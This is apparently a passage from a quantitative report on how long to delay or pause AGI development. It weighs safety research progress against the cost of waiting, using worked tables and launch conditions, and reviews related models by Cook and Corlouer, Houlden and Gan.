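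Serial work is a reason to start early. Soares thought some alignment research might take 25 consecutive years, far longer than the pauses Bostrom usually recommends. Even much shorter serial work could make a large difference. Suppose half of a 50% risk remains until researchers complete ten consecutive years of work, while the other half falls as in Bostrom's model. If AGI arrives after five years and the pause lasts 1.3 years, the work is unfinished and the risk at launch is 35%. If slower development adds another 3.7 years, researchers finish the work and the risk is 8%.

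Slowing development early helps with such work only if the chain of steps would still be unfinished at the end of a late pause. A fast-thinking AI system might finish it during the pause, so the case for an early slowdown is strongest when the remaining steps need slow experiments or when people can't trust the system to do the work.

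## A worked conversion from researchers to the length of a delay

The example starts with 600 full-time researchers, roughly the size of the technical field in 2025. Their work lowers transition risk at an assumed continuous rate of 5% a year, so k is about 0.008% per researcher-year. The field grows by 21% a year (n = ln 1.21, or 0.191), nobody duplicates anyone else's work (a = 1), and launching today would carry a 50% risk. The 5% includes today's AI assistance, which is assumed to stay at the same level.

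The best delay also depends on whether the field keeps growing and whether problems get harder. In the rows with depletion, β is 3.8, the value at which the yearly rate settles at 5% for a field growing at this pace.

| Field | Yearly rate after t years | Risk after t years |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 600 people, with depletion | 0.05/(1 + 0.191t) | 0.5 × (1 + 0.191t)^(−0.262) |
| Growing, with depletion | 0.05 | 0.5 × e^(−0.05t) |
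| Growing, no depletion | 0.05 × 1.21^t | 0.5 × e^(−0.262 × (1.21^t − 1)) |

A frozen field without depletion would also keep a constant rate of 5%, so the middle row covers that case too.

### When to launch if the rate changes

Bostrom's formula for the best delay works only for a constant rate, but his expression for expected remaining life-years works for any risk curve:

L(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

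By the definition of the yearly rate, risk falls by r(t) × p(t) per year. Differentiating L and dividing by e^(−m₀t), the share of people still alive, gives the value of waiting slightly longer:

1 − m₀(1 − p)/m₁ + rp/m₁

The 1 is the life that people enjoy while they wait. The middle term is the loss from people who die during the wait and would have survived a launch, and the last term is the gain from a safer launch. Setting the sum to zero and multiplying by m₁ gives

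p(t) × [m₀ + r(t)] = m₀ − m₁

With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the right side is 0.0243. The left side is 0.0375 today, so waiting is worthwhile. In the growing field without depletion, the left side is still 0.040 after ten years, then falls to 0.025 after 12 and 0.018 after 13. It drops below 0.0243 after 12.1 years.

Binder's rule keeps its form, with r(t) in place of the constant rate:

p(t) = d/(d + r(t))

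The threshold for acceptable risk therefore falls when research speeds up, because it becomes worth waiting for a lower risk, and rises when research slows down.

### Best delays for the three fields

The table uses a background hazard of 0.1% a year for Binder's setting.

| Field | Best delay, Bostrom | Risk at launch | Best delay, Binder | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with depletion | 3.4 years | 44% | 78 years | 24% |
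| Growing, with depletion | 8.7 years | 32% | 65 years | 2.0% |
| Growing, no depletion | 12.1 years | 4.6% | 17 years | 0.08% |

Better research prospects lengthen the delay in Bostrom's setting and shorten it in Binder's, because a year of waiting does 25 times as much harm in Bostrom's. With 2.5% of people dying each year there, waiting makes sense only while research lowers risk quickly. The frozen field's rate drops to about 3% a year within 3.4 years, and after that research saves too few people to justify the deaths, even though the risk is still 44%. Without depletion, growth lets research save enough people to justify waiting until little risk remains.

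In Binder's setting, the loss from waiting is so small that even slow research justifies waiting for decades. The length of the delay then depends mostly on how long research takes to make a launch safe, so faster research means a shorter delay.

With constant rates and a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is longest when the yearly rate at which research lowers risk is a little over three times the background hazard. That rate is 7.9% in Bostrom's setting and 0.33% in Binder's, so a rate of 5% is too low to give the longest delay in Bostrom's setting and far too high in Binder's.

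Faster research benefits people in both settings. In Bostrom's setting, launching today gives an expected 700 years of life. Launching at the best time raises that to 725 years with the frozen field, 770 with growth and depletion, and 997 with growth alone. In Binder's setting, humanity's chance of survival in the same three cases is 70%, 92% and 98%.

Discounting can nearly remove the differences between the fields' best delays. If people value future life-years 3% less for each year of waiting, the condition becomes p × (m₀ + 0.03 + r) = m₀ − m₁. The best delays are then 14.2 years for the frozen field, 15.4 with growth and depletion, and 12.3 with growth alone. Someone with this discount rate could plan a delay of about 14 years without knowing which field is realistic, but the risk at launch could be from 1.5% to 36%.

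### Growth that slows down

The 65-year delay assumes that the field grows by 21% a year for 65 years, which is impossible because it would then have about 144 million researchers. With depletion, it would need all of them to keep lowering risk by 5% a year.

Suppose instead that growth slows to 5% a year after the first five years. Without depletion, the best delay in Bostrom's setting falls only slightly, from 12.1 to 11.7 years, but the risk at launch rises from 4.6% to 12%. In Binder's setting, the delay increases from 17 to 26 years.

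With depletion, the delay in Bostrom's setting falls from 8.7 to 6.5 years, while in Binder's it rises from 65 to 109. The delay of 109 years is longer than the 78 years for a frozen field because research that keeps growing, even slowly, makes it worth waiting longer. A frozen field eventually lowers risk so slowly that launching at a 24% risk is better than waiting. The 109-year figure shouldn't be read as a forecast, since neither the hazard nor the exponents are likely to stay the same for that long.

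### Changing the effect of one researcher

The starting rate is the least certain input. This table shows the best delay in Bostrom's setting if one researcher-year has half or twice the assumed effect. The columns with depletion use a β recalculated so that each starting rate is the settled rate.

| Starting rate | k per researcher-year | Frozen, with depletion | Growing, with depletion | Growing, no depletion |
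|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.004% | 3 months | 14 months | 15.3 years |
| 5% | 0.008% | 3.4 years | 8.7 years | 12.1 years |
| 10% | 0.017% | 5.9 years | 9.5 years | 9.2 years |

If researchers achieve half as much as assumed, the best delay falls from 8.7 years to 14 months with depletion, but rises from 12.1 to 15.3 years without it. Someone who learned only that research was less effective than expected wouldn't know whether to shorten the delay or extend it.

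### Why today's rate can give the wrong answer

Suppose today's risk is 30% instead of 50%. In Bostrom's setting, the left side of the launch condition is then 0.3 × 0.075, or 0.0225. That is below 0.0243, so waiting slightly longer would do harm, and launching at once seems best. That conclusion holds if the yearly rate stays at 5% or falls, because the left side can then only decrease.

In the growing field without depletion, however, the rate rises by 21% a year while the risk at first falls by only about 5%. The left side passes 0.0243 after about a year and stays above it until year ten. By then, research is removing risk at a rate of 34% a year, and a launch carries a risk of just under 7%. A person alive today has a 78% chance of living that long and a 93% chance of surviving the launch, or about 73% overall, compared with 70% if the launch happens today. Waiting raises expected life-years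 from 980 to about 1,026.

Waiting one year lowers expected life by about a year, and people break even only after about two years. In this example, a government should wait if it can sustain a delay for ten years, but launch now if it can manage only one.

Without depletion, waiting is better for any starting risk above about 26%, but a test based on today's rate favors it only above 32%. The test fails between those two values because the launch condition holds at every date when waiting slightly longer makes no difference. At some of those dates, such as the one after about a year in this example, launching is worse than launching slightly earlier or later. Finding the best delay requires calculating L(t) for the whole range of possible dates, including today. In Binder's setting, with a 5% rate, the same mistake can arise only if the starting risk is below about 2%.

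This kind of error has affected published results. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should keep using AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction, and when it should stop. Houlden's 2024 extension added the option of pausing first to make AI safer. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code that chose the pause length had found local optima, which are better than nearby choices but not necessarily the best overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that were missing from the original table.

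### Errors to check for

Confusing annual cuts with continuous rates makes little difference at 5%, since a 5% annual cut is a continuous rate of 5.1%. The error is larger at higher rates. A 90% annual cut is a continuous rate of 2.3, and entering 0.9 in Bostrom's formula instead gives a best delay of 3.3 years rather than 1.7. Calculating the risk after exactly one year exposes the mistake, because a 90% cut should leave 10% of the original risk, while a continuous rate of 0.9 leaves about 41%. Monthly cuts also have to be compounded. Gan's monthly cut of 8.3% comes to 64% a year, but multiplying it by 12 would give almost 100%.

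Counting growth twice is easy when the starting rate comes from a field that has been growing for a long time. With depletion, the rate stays at 5% only because the field keeps growing. Someone who also raises the rate by 21% a year is using the curve for a field without depletion. In Bostrom's setting, they would launch after 12.1 years, believing the risk was 4.6% when it was 27%. In Binder's, they would launch after 17 years, believing the risk was below 0.1% when it was 21%. Freezing the workforce in the model reveals the mistake, because the yearly rate should start to fall immediately if problems are getting harder.

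AI assistance can be counted twice in the same way. The high early rates in Bostrom's phased model already include help from the new system. Doubling those rates to allow for AI assistance would leave 27% of the starting risk after 1.3 years instead of 52%. A model with a separate factor for AI assistance should give the original rate when that factor is set to 1.

Using today's rate for a distant year can make a delay worse than no delay. Suppose effort is frozen and problems get harder, but a planner assumes research will keep lowering risk by 5% a year. The planner waits 8.7 years, which gives people an expected 699 years of life, compared with 700 from launching at once and 725 from waiting 3.4 years. The easiest check is to write down the workforce and yearly rate for the last year of the delay and see whether both are believable, which the 144 million researchers above are not.

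Averaging uncertain rates before calculating the delay makes research look too effective. Suppose there is an even chance that research lowers risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year and an even chance that it achieves nothing. The average rate is 5%, which gives a best delay of 8.7 years. But the average risk after ten years is 34%, compared with 30% at a steady 5% rate. Most of the remaining risk by then comes from the possibility that research doesn't work, so the effective yearly rate has dropped to 2.7%. Uncertainty about the rate affects the risk curve much as depletion does.

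If people must choose the date today, they should average the risk at each date and then find the best delay, which is 5.5 years in Bostrom's setting. In Binder's setting, the same correction shortens the delay from 65 years to 35. Averaging the best delays for the two possible rates also gives the wrong answer. In Bostrom's setting, it gives 4.7 years, the average of zero and 9.5.

Finding out which rate is true would be better still. If people learned this at the start, they would either launch at once or wait 9.5 years, and their expected remaining life would be about 800 years instead of 744.

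### Models that already include effort

Some models include research effort from the start, but not all of them choose the length of a delay. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a funder who decides how much to spend each year on safety research and on influencing AI developers. In their model, the date of artificial general intelligence is uncertain and the funder can't change it. They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, when the community was spending at most 3%.

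In their central case, the rate of research progress rises with spending to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget makes progress only 23% faster. About 3% of the research stock goes out of date each year. These values are guesses, and Cook reported thinking about some of them for as little as five minutes.

Anyone who borrows parameters from this model has to translate them first. Cook and Corlouer set the effect of existing research on new progress to zero, so the same spending adds the same amount of research each year, which is a shrinking share of a growing stock. Their zero therefore corresponds to β = 1 in the equation for r used in this report's examples, not to an absence of depletion. With the same 600 researchers, 21% growth and 5% starting rate, this gives a best delay of 12.6 years in Bostrom's setting and 31 in Binder's.

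Cook and Corlouer also use a different relation between research and risk, in which the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as society becomes better prepared. If preparedness grows by a constant amount each year, the yearly rate at which risk falls is proportional to 1 − p, the current chance of success. Research that lowers a 50% risk at 5% a year would lower a 90% risk at 1% a year, and would approach 10% a year once little risk remained. Starting from a 50% risk, the best delay is 11.5 years in Bostrom's setting and 46 in Binder's, compared with 8.7 and 65 if the rate stays at 5%.

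Their results also suggest that extra effort just before a launch could be valuable. In one version, the funder gets six months' warning that artificial general intelligence is coming and can spend 10% of its money in that time. This raises the model's measure of success by 36% compared with no warning. A year's warning, with 20% of the money available, raises it by 56%.

In Houlden's model, the length of a pause is a choice, but the yearly extinction risk from AI falls at a rate of 10% or 20% per year of pause, however many people work on safety. At the 10% rate, a five-year pause lowers a yearly risk of 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. Houlden acknowledges that a pause needs investment in safety to have this effect and suggests adding such investment to the model. The length of the pause could be replaced with k times the researcher-years completed during it, so that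 a pause in which nobody worked on safety would leave the risk unchanged.

Gan includes both effort and delay, and calculates how productive research must be to keep the delay within a limit. In the scenario, developing the final system normally takes 18 months, and a regulator allows 12 more, which sets a 30-month deadline. Safety research must cut that system's monthly hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings, to meet the regulator's safety limit. If a lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

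That 57% is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for building the system. Gan also tests a practical plan in which the lab spends a year entirely on safety, then follows its normal development schedule while putting all its spare computing power into safety. This plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. A regulator using this method plans for the lowest productivity it can't rule out, which avoids the problem of averaging uncertain rates.

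More effort can also replace some of the delay. In a companion paper, Gan considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while every stage of development stays on schedule. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, though customers lose about 11.5% of their services during that period.

The launch conditions above don't apply directly to Gan's models, because in them the danger builds up during development instead of arriving all at once at launch. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an extreme case in which AI systems pose a constant danger for every month they are in use, and training more capable ones adds no further danger. In that case, if safety research continues at its usual pace, slowing development only makes a catastrophe more likely, because people are exposed to the danger for more months.
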